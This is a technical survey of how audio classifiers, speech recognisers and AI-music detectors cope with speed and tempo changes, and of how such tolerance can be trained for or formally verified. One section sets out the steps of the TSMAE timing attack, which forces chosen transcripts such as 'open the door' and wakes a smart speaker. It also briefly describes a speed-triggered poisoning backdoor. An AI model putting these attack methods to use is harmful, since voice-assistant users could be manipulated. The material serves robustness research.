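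In *VCB Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, changing the speed did not change Qwen2.5-Omni's score. For less robust models, altered speed was among the most difficult conditions, along with echo, elderly voices and mispronunciation. A model's score can stay the same even when its answers change, for example if it gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right and ten others right that it used to get wrong.

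*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) measures consistency more directly, using Fleiss' kappa, with speed as one of several variables. Kappa is 1 if a model always gives the same answer and about 0 if its answers agree only as often as expected by chance. It was only about 0.4 to 0.8 even for changes of accent and speaker gender, which the models handled relatively well. Consistency is closer than accuracy to local robustness, the property that formal verification is meant to prove, because local robustness requires the same label for every version of a clip.

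Fast speech can also worsen a model's performance when it is in the prompt's examples, not just in the recording the model has to answer about. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with SpiritLM, a model that learns a task from a few spoken examples in its prompt. Fast examples made it perform substantially worse. Slow examples did not, and a single slow one helped slightly. The proposed explanation is that fast speech packs the same content into less input, leaving the model less to learn from.

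### Networks and listeners at extreme tempos

*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) reports tests of several designs of speech recogniser at tempos from α = 0.25 to α = 4, without changing the pitch. Errors were lowest at the original tempo and highest at the two extremes, and they grew faster when speech was sped up than when it was slowed down. The human data used for comparison show the same asymmetry, with people's performance getting progressively worse up to a factor of three or four.

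Adolfi and colleagues deliberately compared the human and network curves by eye, looking for the typical human pattern, and did not calculate how closely the numbers agree. A network could therefore match the shape of the human curve and still make many more errors than a person at α = 2.

In another experiment, Adolfi and colleagues cut speech into 250 ms windows, compressed each to a third of its length (about 83 ms) and added 167 ms of silence, so that each window still began at its original time. Pauses like these help people recover words from heavily compressed speech, as they did for Gransier and colleagues' listeners, but none of the networks recovered in the same way. Perhaps listeners use the silence to finish processing what they have just heard, while a network gains nothing from it because it does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of input.

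### Emotion, voice disorders, stuttering and music

Classifiers with a short list of labels usually need an input of fixed length, which causes a problem that most recognisers avoid. In *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications*, Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana (2026) tested such classifiers on two tasks. One was to identify seven emotions in 2,800 short utterances by two actresses. The other was to distinguish healthy from disordered voices in recordings of a sustained "ah". They trained the networks on unaltered recordings only.

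The speed test changed the tempo of each clip by a random factor α, then cut or zero-padded the result to its original length. The natural logarithm of α followed a bell curve centered on zero. At the strongest setting, about two thirds of the clips had α between 0.77 and 1.3. A single accuracy figure therefore combines clips that hardly changed with clips that ran at 0.6 or 1.7 times their original speed.

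Accuracy fell gradually as the changes grew. Angry, fearful and sad speech remained fairly easy to classify, while accuracy fell most for disgust, happiness and pleasant surprise. Tran and colleagues suggest that these last three emotions depend more on rhythm, and anger and fear more on overall energy and spectrum. They mainly studied a hybrid network whose first layer simulates a small quantum circuit. Under tempo changes, the best hybrid made about 82 errors on emotions for every 100 made by an ordinary network of similar size, and about 93 on voice disorders. The smaller gain on voice disorders is plausible, since a steady vowel has little timing to disturb. Because the circuit was simulated on an ordinary computer, the result applies to a way of transforming the input, not to quantum hardware.

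Stuttering detection is especially demanding because its labels concern timing. In *Revisiting Rule-Based Stuttering Detection*, a preprint from a health company, Zhang (2025) reports F1 scores for speech at different tempos, produced with WSOLA. F1 combines the share of true events that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
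|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with fixed time limits | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Rules that adapt to speaking rate | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| SSDM, a neural network | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The adaptive rules count a steady sound as a prolongation only if it lasts longer than 1.2 divided by the number of syllables per second, which gives a limit in seconds. At four syllables per second, the limit is 300 ms. If the recording is played at half speed, an ordinary 200 ms vowel lasts 400 ms, and a fixed limit of 300 ms produces a false alarm. The adaptive limit grows to 600 ms, so the rules don't count the vowel as a prolongation. At double speed, a 500 ms prolongation shrinks to 250 ms, and the fixed limit misses it.

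The neural network tolerates the changes about as well as the adaptive rules do, although nobody programmed the correction into it. Zhang does not name the recordings used in this comparison or give margins of error, so small differences between the two mean little, but the fixed rules' performance drops too far to dismiss for that reason.

Bob Sturm had already shown in the 2010s that a highly rated music classifier, which identified ballroom dances, depended heavily on tempo. Small tempo changes that preserved the pitch could alter its answers. Tempo is a legitimate clue to a dance, but it shouldn't override the rhythm when the change is too small for a dancer to identify the piece as a different dance.

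The error rates of speech recognisers are at best a rough guide to those of keyword spotters. Keyword spotters are usually much smaller models, and they seem to rely mainly on short, local sound patterns. In an experiment that also covered speech recognisers and speaker verification, models kept about 84 percent of their accuracy on inputs with shuffled timing. Such a network should tolerate a moderate tempo change better than a speed change, because a tempo change leaves the local patterns largely intact, while a speed change shifts them in frequency.

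### Why the errors occur

It is difficult to assign the errors to causes because so few studies change pitch and duration separately on the same system.

| Study | Task | Type of change | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and Zou | Transcription | Speed | Both sides of 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | Transcription | Speed, tempo and pitch, each alone | 0.5 to 0.875 and 1.25 to 2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Transcription | Not stated | 1.5 |
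| *PolySpeech-100* | Speech understanding | Speed | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Adolfi and colleagues | Transcription | Tempo | 0.25 to 4 |
| Zhang | Stuttering | Tempo | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tran and colleagues | Emotion, voice disorders | Tempo and pitch, each alone | Random, mostly 0.77 to 1.3 at most |

**Shifted frequencies.** Canary is sensitive to both speed and pitch changes, which suggests that some of its errors occur because sounds move into different mel bands. Tran and colleagues tested emotion classifiers on clips whose pitch they shifted, in most cases by no more than about half a semitone. At the strongest setting, the ordinary network recognised only 69.7 percent of happy utterances, although it had been almost perfect on the originals. A speed change of α ≈ 1.03 also shifts the pitch by half a semitone. If the network is as sensitive to pitch shifts caused by speed changes, it would misclassify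 many happy utterances well within the range from 0.9 to 1.1. However, all the utterances came from two actresses, so the network may rely unusually heavily on the exact pitch of their voices.

Faster speech gives a network fewer time steps for each sound. Some recognisers also have a hard limit on how many letters they can output per second. The version of wav2vec2 in these tests produces 50 outputs per second, and each can add at most one letter or space to the transcript. English at an ordinary pace has roughly 15 letters and spaces per second. At α = 4 this becomes 60, so the network cannot spell out every word even if it recognises them all. The limit doesn't affect slow speech, where the network only has to treat many successive outputs as one letter. This would explain part of the asymmetry that Adolfi and colleagues found, but not why errors already increase at much milder speeds.

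Cropping a slowed clip to its original length cuts off the end, which at α = 0.8 is a fifth of the original content. A recogniser that accepts recordings of any length loses nothing, so its error rate underestimates the effect of slowing on a fixed-length classifier. Tran and colleagues also shifted clips earlier or later without changing their speed, filling the gap with zeros and dropping whatever fell off the other end. This reduced accuracy by 20 to 50 percent, the largest drop among their four kinds of change. Moving a sound and cutting off part of a clip are therefore harmful even at the original speed, and a speed change with a fixed input length often does both.

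**Stretching artefacts.** In a pure tempo test, some errors may come from smeared or doubled consonants. A tester can estimate the share of such errors by slowing a clip to α = 0.8 and then speeding it up by 1.25 with the same software. This restores the original duration but adds two rounds of artefacts, so any new errors must come from the processing. None of the studies in the table describes such a control, which matters most at the ends of the ranges, where the artefacts are strongest.

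Many older recognisers work in two stages. An acoustic model predicts sounds or letters, and a language model then selects likely words. The language model usually corrects mistakes, such as "kichen" for "kitchen", but it can also introduce them. In a test with 1,000 recordings of the command "take a picture" at altered speeds, the language model sometimes replaced the acoustic model's correct output with a wrong phrase. Keyword spotters normally have no language model, so they avoid these errors but also lack its corrections.

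### From average errors to the worst case

These results are all averages over many recordings, so they don't show how many recordings a classifier gets right at every speed. Suppose a classifier mislabels five of 100 clips at each of 20 speeds, so its accuracy is always 95 percent. If the same five clips fail each time, the other 95 are correct at every tested speed. But if a different five fail at each speed, every clip fails at one of the speeds. The error curve is the same in both cases, but the first classifier is far safer against someone who can choose the speed.

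The TSMAE ("time-scale modification adversary example") attack changes the speed of only parts of a recording and adds no noise. Before building it, its developers measured the effect of speed on 100,000 clips and found that recognisers dropped, replaced and inserted words. The simpler version of the attack is meant to produce any wrong transcript, and changing a single segment as short as 20 ms can be enough. The other version is meant to produce a particular transcript, such as "open the door".

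The attack doesn't need access to the network's internal numbers. It searches by particle swarm optimisation, a method loosely modelled on flocks of birds:

1. The program creates a set of candidates, each of which specifies which segments to alter and by how much.
2. It produces the altered recording for each candidate, sends it to the recogniser and scores the transcript by how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
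3. It moves each candidate part of the way towards the best version that candidate has had so far and towards the best that any candidate has found, with some randomness added.
4. It repeats the scoring and moving until one of the candidates succeeds.

The simpler version always succeeded within 50 attempts against DeepSpeech, an open recogniser. In one example, changing a short part of "Restart phone now" made DeepSpeech write "Return". The developers also demonstrated the attack on the open recogniser Sphinx and on commercial services from IBM, Google, Baidu and iFLYTEK. An altered recording of the words "an elector", played from a small loudspeaker, woke an Amazon Echo more than seven metres away.

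The DeepSpeech version in the demonstrations dates from 2020, and the success rate may not carry over to recognisers trained on far more varied speech. The targeted examples also start from phrases that already resemble the goal, such as "An old pen of the doctor" for "open the door", so they don't show that a change of timing can turn any sentence into any other. A recording whose segments run at very different speeds may also sound odd enough for a listener to notice, or may no longer contain the original words.

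Other attacks also manipulate timing. One uses a generative network to alter a speaker's pitch and speech rate so that the result still resembles natural speech. In another, the attacker adds speed-altered recordings with false labels to the training data of a speaker-recognition system. The system then works normally until it receives speech at the altered speed, so testing it at the original speed would not reveal the attack.

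For other kinds of signal, such as readings from medical or motion sensors, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa based attacks on dynamic time warping, which measures how different two series are by stretching and compressing them locally until they line up as well as possible, then adding up the remaining differences. For example, the series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 differ by 5 in two places when compared position by position. After alignment they do not differ at all, because each contains a single peak of the same height. Limiting this aligned distance therefore allows changes of timing that the usual limit on each separate number would exclude.

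### Grids over one speed and over many

A simple grid of speeds is enough to test a uniform speed change. Covering the range from 0.9 to 1.1 in steps of 0.001 takes 201 runs per clip, which a small network can complete in seconds at most. The grid will reveal any failure at the tested speeds and roughly how wide the failing interval is. An optimisation method could need fewer runs, but it might stop at a bad speed and miss a worse one.

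Local warps cannot be tested exhaustively. A one-second clip has 50 segments of 20 ms, and allowing only five speeds for each gives 5^50 combinations, or about 9 × 10^34. A computer that classified a million clips per second would need more than 10^21 years to try them all. Forbidding abrupt speed changes between segments would reduce the number, but there would still be far too many to test. Attackers therefore use search methods such as particle swarms, which can miss warps that cause errors.

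An attack that changes the speed of only one segment falls between these extremes. With 50 segments and four other speeds to choose from, there are just 200 possibilities. A tester could try every one, which for short clips would be more reliable than running the swarm.

Even a fine grid leaves the speeds between its points untested. To rule out errors there, the tester needs a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change with speed. Let g(α) be the correct label's score at playback speed α minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier is right whenever g(α) is above zero. Suppose g can change by at most L for each unit of α, and the grid has steps of size h. Every speed in the range is then within h/2 of a tested one, so if g is greater than L·h/2 at every tested speed, it is also above zero at every speed in between.

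It is hard to find a valid L that is small enough to be useful. L can't be derived from the differences between neighbouring test results, because g may rise and fall again between two tested speeds. A limit derived from the waveform is valid but tends to be very large. One second into a clip, the value of a 4,000 Hz tone can change at a rate of 2π × 4,000, or about 25,000 times its amplitude, per unit of α. With h = 0.001, this limit allows the value to change by more than 12 times the amplitude within half a step, although a tone can never change by more than twice its amplitude. To keep the possible change below a tenth of the amplitude, the tester would need about 25,000 speeds per clip, even without allowing for how strongly the network magnifies changes in its input.

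## Which training methods and designs make a classifier tolerate speed changes?

A classifier whose scores change little with speed makes fewer errors, and testers can check it at fewer speeds. Developers can train an ordinary network on speed-changed recordings or choose a design whose output hardly changes with speed. Training is easier to add to an existing system, but most published gains come from tests on original-speed recordings, so they are weak evidence of tolerance.

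### Training on altered copies

The usual method, speed perturbation, comes from Ko and colleagues. They add two resampled copies of every training recording, at α = 0.9 and α = 1.1, each with the original transcript. The table gives word error rates for five speech recognition tasks.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Without copies | With copies | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALE (Mandarin broadcasts) | 100 | 17.51% | 17.16% | 2.0% |
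| TED-LIUM (talks) | 118 | 17.9% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 300 | 20.7% | 19.3% | 6.7% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 960 | 12.93% | 12.51% | 3.2% |
| ASpIRE (distant microphones) | 5,500 | 30.8% | 30.7% | 0.3% |

Without ASpIRE, the reductions average about 4.0 percent, slightly below the 4.3 percent in the paper's abstract. Ko and colleagues suspect that ASpIRE gained so little because its training data already contained copies with artificial echo. Longer training does not explain the gains elsewhere. On Switchboard, the error rate fell to 19.7 percent even when total training time stayed about the same, and on the Mandarin task, extra training without the speed-changed copies made the recogniser slightly worse.

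The gains from training on speed-changed copies seem to come mostly from the shifted frequencies, which make one speaker sound like several people with different vocal tracts, rather than from the changed timing. With equal training time on Switchboard, copies with shifted frequencies but unchanged timing gave an error rate of 19.9 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for copies whose tempo was changed with WSOLA.

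A comparison in *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) supports this reading. Replacing the speed-changed copies with 300 hours of synthetic speech in many voices lowered the error rate from 13.4 to 12.6 percent on one test set and from 19.2 to 18.7 percent on another. The paper credits the variety of speakers and describes speed perturbation as preserving the speaker's identity. But resampling also shifts the resonances of the voice. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses it for that reason, to create "pseudo-speakers" for a system that extracts one person's voice from a recording. Training that system to treat the altered copy as a different person makes it more sensitive to speed, whereas training a keyword spotter on the same copy makes it less sensitive.

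Speed and tempo augmentation has been popular for children's speech because training recordings are scarce. Chen and colleagues added copies of the recordings with changed speed or tempo at α = 0.85, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.15, along with copies with artificial echo, and the character error rate fell from 14.77 to 14.13 percent. They added all the copies at once, so the result does not show how much the tempo copies contributed.

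A recogniser might also benefit from training copies whose speed varies within the sentence. Lo, Chao and colleagues (2020), in *The NTNU System at the Interspeech 2020 Non-Native Childrens Speech ASR Challenge*, located the words with an existing recogniser and changed the speed of each separately. One copy had 80 percent of its words at α = 1.1 and the rest at 0.9, and another reversed the proportions. With parts of the spectrogram also masked, the error rate was 20.57 percent for word-level changes, 19.92 for whole-utterance changes, and 19.80 for both. The 0.12-point difference between using both and using whole-utterance changes alone is too small, on 562 recordings, to show that the word-level copies help.

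Fixed factors also leave gaps between the training speeds. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) draws a new random factor each time it alters a recording, so the network trains on many different speeds. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), a system that checks who is speaking, uses ten fixed factors between 0.9 and 1.1 because fixed factors let the software reuse its resampling filters. Its settings imply that only about 3 percent of training examples are sped up or slowed down, which is unlikely to produce much tolerance.

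### Time warping in SpecAugment

SpecAugment alters the log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform. It masks blocks of time and frequency, and it can warp time. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) defines the warp as moving a random moment in the spectrogram earlier or later by a random distance of up to W frames. The two ends stay in place, so the part on one side of that moment stretches and the part on the other side shrinks. If the middle of a 98-frame clip moves five frames later, the first half runs at α ≈ 0.91 and the second at α ≈ 1.11.

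This warp never changes the clip's total length or moves energy between frequency bands, so a network trained on it does not learn to handle the extra padding, cropped endings or shifted frequencies that a speed change can cause. The warp is closer to the uneven timing of natural speech, although it allows only two speeds per clip.

Time warping has helped little in ablations, which remove one component at a time and measure the effect. Lo and colleagues left it out because it took a lot of computation and did not help significantly in the original SpecAugment experiments. In *Frame-level SpecAugment for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Hybrid ASR Systems* (2020), warping alone helped less than either kind of masking alone. Adding it to both kinds of masking brought no improvement on recordings sampled at 16,000 Hz but cut errors by a further 3.5 percent on recordings sampled at 8,000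 Hz. *A Policy-based Approach to the SpecAugment Method for Low Resource E2E ASR* (2022) describes a training program that adjusts how often it uses each alteration, and the resulting probability for time warping was low. All these results come from ordinary test recordings, so time warping could still help with warped speech.

### Gains on speed-changed recordings

*SiamCTC* (Eom, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2026) trains one network to produce matching sequences of outputs for an original recording and an altered copy, and tests it at several speeds. The outputs must match in order but not in exact timing, so training can pair a sound in frame 50 of the original with the same sound in frame 42 of a faster copy. An additional training term prevents the network from matching the sequences trivially by giving every frame the same output.

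Eom and colleagues further trained a pretrained HuBERT on speech at 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times the original speed. They then measured the share of speech sounds it misidentified at the same speeds.

| Network | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 6.52% | 5.41% | 6.28% |
| HuBERT with SiamCTC | below 4.6% | 4.32% | 4.7% |

HuBERT's errors rise by about a fifth at α = 0.8, while the retrained network's rise by less than a tenth at either end of the speed range. The retrained network is therefore more tolerant of speed changes as well as more accurate overall. However, the comparison lacks a HuBERT trained further on the same altered copies without the flexible matching, so the copies alone might account for much of the gain. The test also uses only the training speeds.

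A network can do well at every training speed and still fail between them, so a test should include speeds that were not in the training data. In *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling*, Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary convolutional network to recognise spoken digits at five tempos (α = 0.1, 0.4, 1, 2.5 and 10) and tested it at these and four tempos in between. It did poorly at the new tempos. Even at the training tempos, it did worse than a network trained on a single tempo did at that tempo, possibly because the total number of examples stayed the same, leaving a fifth as many for each tempo. Neighbouring training tempos differed by a factor of 2.5 or 4, so a network trained at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 might not fail in the same way at 0.95.

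### Turning a speed change into a shift

A network's design can make some of this training unnecessary. On a logarithmic frequency axis, changing the speed by a factor of α moves the whole spectrum by log α. A convolution slides a small pattern of weights w, called a filter, along its input x and computes a score z_k = Σ_f w_f·x_(f+k) at each position k. If the input moves by d positions, so do the scores, and their maximum stays the same. The network passes on only this maximum, max_k z_k.

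Dugelay and colleagues use this in their detector of AI-generated music. Many music generators build up a waveform from a coarser signal through layers called transposed convolutions, which leave faint peaks of energy at fixed frequencies. The peaks depend on the generator's structure, not on the song. The detector looks for them as follows:

1. It computes a spectrogram and averages it over time to obtain a single spectrum.
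2. It resamples the spectrum onto a logarithmic axis with 1,920 positions per octave (a doubling of frequency).
3. It subtracts a smooth baseline, which leaves only the narrow peaks.
4. It slides one learned filter along the result and takes the highest score as evidence that the track is AI-generated. The position of that score gives an estimate of α.

Suppose a generator leaves peaks at 8,000 and 11,200 Hz. At α = 1.05 they move to 8,400 and 11,760 Hz, shifts of 400 and 560 Hz. On the logarithmic axis both move up by about 135 positions, so the same filter still matches them.

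The paper's text gives the frequency factor as 1/α, but it should be α. This error does not undermine the results, because the equation for the shifted spectrum and the training target for the filter position are both consistent with multiplying by α.

The table shows F1 scores on genuine music and tracks generated by Suno v5. In the speed-changed sets, α is between 0.7 and 1.4. The comparison detector, by Afchar and colleagues, looks for the same peaks on an ordinary frequency axis.

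| Training recordings | Test recordings | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Original | Speed-changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed-changed | Original | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| Speed-changed | Speed-changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

Training on altered copies helps the detector that uses an ordinary frequency axis, but the detector still does badly on speed-changed tracks and gets worse on unaltered ones. A larger network might gain more from the same copies, because this detector has one weight per frequency and cannot represent a pattern that moves between frequencies. Dugelay and colleagues tested a much larger network, SpecTTTra, without retraining it, and its score fell from 0.965 to 0.552 on tracks from the older Suno v3.5.

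The logarithmic detector outperforms the ordinary one at every speed factor other than 1, and its F1 score stays above 0.8 up to α = 1.5, just outside its training range. Its estimates of α are off by only 0.0004 on average.

Dugelay and colleagues call their detector invariant by construction, but the invariance is not exact, because speed changes lower its scores for AI-generated tracks. Trained without speed-changed data, it still reaches an AUC of 0.986 on speed-changed tracks. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated track gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one.) However, the F1 score in that test is only 0.732, which, together with the reported precision of 0.993, implies that the detector misses about 42 percent of the AI-generated tracks. Their scores mostly stay above those of genuine music but often fall below the detection threshold.

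Part of the loss probably occurs because the detector uses only the band from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. At α = 0.7, peaks originally below about 7,143 Hz fall below the band, and at α = 1.4, peaks originally above about 11,429 Hz rise above it. Resampling and interpolation may also blur the narrow peaks. Pitch shifting that keeps the duration harms detection more, because the time-stretching step weakens the peaks. After such shifting, even the detector trained on speed-changed tracks has an F1 score of only 0.279 on Suno v5, though its AUC is still 0.963.

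The maximum discards the position of the pattern and therefore its absolute frequency. This matters little when the spacing of the peaks identifies the generator, but distinguishing a low warning tone from a high one requires the position. A designer can limit the loss by taking the maximum only over shifts between log 0.9 and log 1.1. On an axis with 1,920 positions per octave, this allows shifts of about 292 positions down and 264 up, so a tone an octave higher still counts as different.

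A keyword spotter could use the same idea in the upper mel bands, where the spacing is nearly logarithmic. The bands would need to be narrow enough to register small shifts, and the spotter would still have to handle the change in timing.

### Ignoring changes of tempo

The simplest way to handle altered timing is to pool the network's outputs over time, replacing the values for all frames with their average or maximum. If every sound in a word becomes 5 percent shorter, each still makes up the same share of the word, so the average barely changes. Padding the end of a recording with silent frames lowers the average. ReDimNet2+ avoids this by repeating short recordings until they fill the input.

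Pooling over time loses the order of events. "Stop" and "pots" contain roughly the same sounds, so an average over separate frames would be almost the same for both. Convolutions before pooling preserve the order within the stretch each filter covers. But a filter long enough to recognise a whole syllable is also sensitive to the syllable's duration, so pooling alone does not make a classifier tolerate speed changes.

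A scale-equivariant convolution applies the same filter at several widths. For example, a filter that covers 20 frames could have copies that cover 18 and 22. When a sound shrinks from 20 frames to 18, the best match moves from the 20-frame copy to the 18-frame copy, and taking the maximum over the copies removes the difference. The copies share their weights, so three widths require about three times the computation but no additional weights to learn. *Multi-Time-Scale Convolution for Emotion Recognition from Speech Audio Signals* (2020) presents such a layer, which can replace an ordinary convolution. It argues that training on altered copies of the recordings requires a larger network and still does not guarantee consistent behaviour across tempos. A finite set of widths does not guarantee this either, since a sound that lasts 19 frames fits neither neighbouring copy exactly.

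Stretching a filter in time imitates a tempo change on a spectrogram, but on a raw waveform it changes duration and pitch together, as a speed change does. *Wavelet Networks* (2020) describes a design for raw signals that is equivariant to scale and position.

SITHCon, a network by Jacques and colleagues, represents time on a logarithmic axis. At each moment, it summarises the recent past as 400 averages, each centred about 2 percent further back than the one before and taken over a proportionally wider window. Playing a sound at α = 1.05 shifts its pattern by about 2.4 places along this list. The network then applies a convolution and takes the maximum, so the shift doesn't change the result. Adding averages to a trained network extends the range of tempos it tolerates and requires no new weights, as Jacques and colleagues confirmed on Morse code.

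SITHCon was trained on spoken digits at their original tempo and tested at tempos from a tenth to ten times the original, with pitch unchanged. It remained accurate over roughly a tenfold range of tempos, while an ordinary convolutional network with more than twice as many weights soon dropped to chance accuracy as the tempo moved away from the original. The range extends well beyond what people can understand, and the task has only ten words, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for performance on everyday speech. SITHCon does not handle the frequency shift that comes with a true speed change, which would require a logarithmic axis for frequency as well.

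SITHCon discards absolute duration. It can still use the length of a vowel relative to its neighbours, so it may distinguish the Japanese words *kado* and *kādo*, but it cannot tell a long beep from a short one when there are no other sounds around them. Each filter also takes its own maximum, so one filter may match a sound as if it were sped up while another matches the next sound as if it were slowed down. The network may therefore accept patterns that no single change of tempo could produce.

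### Normalising the speed before classification

Another option is to estimate a recording's speed, convert the recording to a standard speed and then use an ordinary classifier. Jacques and colleagues mention dynamic time warping as an older method for recognising signals at unfamiliar rates. But because it can align a recording with any stored example, it can also make different words look more alike, especially words with the same sounds but different durations.

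*Time-warping estimation via stationarity-based learning of the de-warped signal* (2026) presents a convolutional network that estimates how much a time-warped signal has been sped up or slowed down at each moment. As the title indicates, the network learns from how steady the signal's statistics become once the warp is undone. Steadiness is a reasonable aim for the hum of a machine whose speed drifts, but speech is harder because its sounds change even at a constant speaking rate.

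Speaking rate is hard to estimate from a one-second clip. A keyword may have only one syllable, and whether 400 ms is slow or fast depends on the word, which the classifier has yet to identify. If the estimate is off by 5 percent, correcting a normal recording makes it run 5 percent too fast or too slow. Correction is safer when the signal contains a fixed reference, such as mains hum at a known frequency or the peaks left by a music generator.

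Some systems normalise only frequency. Lo and colleagues rescale each speaker's frequency axis to compensate for vocal tract length. In their early experiments, applying this only to the test recordings worked better than applying it to both the training and test recordings. Normalisation removes the original rate or pitch from the classifier's input, but the classifier can still receive the estimated value as an extra number. An emotion classifier could then still use fast speech as a sign of excitement.

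### Training against the worst speed

Random altered copies teach a network to do well on average. Adversarial training instead looks for the alteration that currently causes the most trouble for each example and trains on that. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies it to speaker recognition, with a general set of allowed perturbations. For speed changes, the set would contain the clips s(αt) with α from 0.9 to 1.1, and training would look for weights θ that minimise the average over the training clips of

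max over α of loss(N_θ(s(αt)), y),

where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the network N_θ is.

Searching for the worst speed at each step adds a lot of computation to training. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) note in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* that computing attacks makes adversarial training very time-consuming. They deal with added noise, where an attack has to choose thousands of values, whereas a speed change has only one. Trying 21 speeds takes 21 runs of the network, and a normal training step takes about as much computation as three runs, so each step would take 24 runs instead of three, or eight times as much computation. Drawing four random speeds and training on the worst would take a little over twice as much computation as normal training but would often miss the worst speed in the range.

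Training for robustness may also reduce accuracy. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020), training against added noise made all the classifiers more robust but considerably reduced their performance, and attacks with no limit on the size of the noise still succeeded. The loss from training on speed changes could be smaller, because mild changes leave the sounds of a word intact. It may also depend on the design. Training the music detectors on random speeds lowered their F1 score on unaltered tracks by 0.113 with an ordinary frequency axis, but by only 0.005 with a logarithmic one.

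A network trained on whichever of 21 speeds gives the highest loss may still fail at speeds between them. Training for verified tolerance would instead minimize an upper bound on the loss over the whole range of speeds, as calculated by a verifier. If that bound is much higher than the true worst loss, training may reduce accuracy to prevent errors that no speed in the range would cause.

None of the studies described here trains a classifier this way for speed changes, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In the closest result, Kushnir and colleagues fine-tuned a detector of synthetic voices on a tenth of the samples from a speech generator and checked it on the rest. Fine-tuning improved their statistical verification results by a factor of up to 1.5 to 3. But the check covered voices from the same generator, not a range of speeds, and the training used ordinary examples instead of a calculated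 limit on the error.

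## How can one prove that an audio classifier withstands added noise?

Researchers first developed verifiers for added noise, and the proofs about speed changes reuse most of that work.

### The query and its possible answers

Nobody can write a formula that picks out every waveform of the word "stop". *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats, and adds that anyone who had such a formula would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to define because the definition only requires comparing the network's answers with one another.

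Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, computes Ax + b from a table of weights A and a list of constants b, and applies an activation function to the results. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

Suppose a network labels a recording "stop". To prove that noise of at most ε on each sample cannot change this label, a verifier checks whether any input within that bound gives another label a score at least as high as that of "stop". If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network labels every input within the bound "stop". If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. The verifier may also reach its time limit without an answer, in which case the classifier may or may not be robust.

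A counterexample can be easy to overlook. Bollig describes a network with three ReLU neurons whose purpose is hard to guess from its weights. For the inputs 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it outputs 9.026, so it seems to return roughly the larger input. But for −10 and −10 it outputs 0.07, so this pair is a counterexample to the claim that the output always lies within 1 of the larger input.

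The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty makes sense because people need to be able to rely on a proof. *Fast and Complete* (2020) calls a verifier sound if its users can always trust its claim that a property holds. A verifier that always gives up is sound by this definition, but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query one way or the other.

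Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them, but rounding complicates close cases. Computers round the result of each calculation, while many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so a label that narrowly has the highest score in a proof might not have it on a real machine. In 2026 the organisers tightened their checks, and a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the stated set of inputs. If it satisfies the condition on the scores only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool that reported a proof.

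### From intervals to linear bounds

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the calculation works. Let its only input x be the noise on one sample, anywhere from −1 to 1. The neurons compute

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 0.5),

and the score of "stop" minus the score of "go" is

m = b − a + 0.1.

The classifier outputs "stop" as long as m is above zero. In a network this small, one can see that m is always positive. Up to x = −0.5, both neurons output zero and m is 0.1. Then m rises to 0.6 at x = 0 and stays there. Nobody can trace the curve like this for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier calculates a lower bound for m instead.

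The simplest way is to calculate with intervals. Here a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 1.5. The smallest b and the largest a give m ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything about the label, because it combines b = 0, which requires x to be at most −0.5, with a = 1, which requires x to be 1, and no input can do both. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the general rule that the lower limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of every variable with a positive weight and the upper limit of every variable with a negative one. The calculation is quick, but it ignores that all neurons depend on the same input, so the bounds can get looser from layer to layer.

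Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. On the range from −1 to 1, the neuron a never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The neuron b never falls below x + 0.5. Putting both into the formula for m gives

m ≥ (x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1 = x/2 + 0.1.

The worst case is x = −1, where the bound is −0.4. This is better than −0.9 because x appears in both lines and partly cancels.

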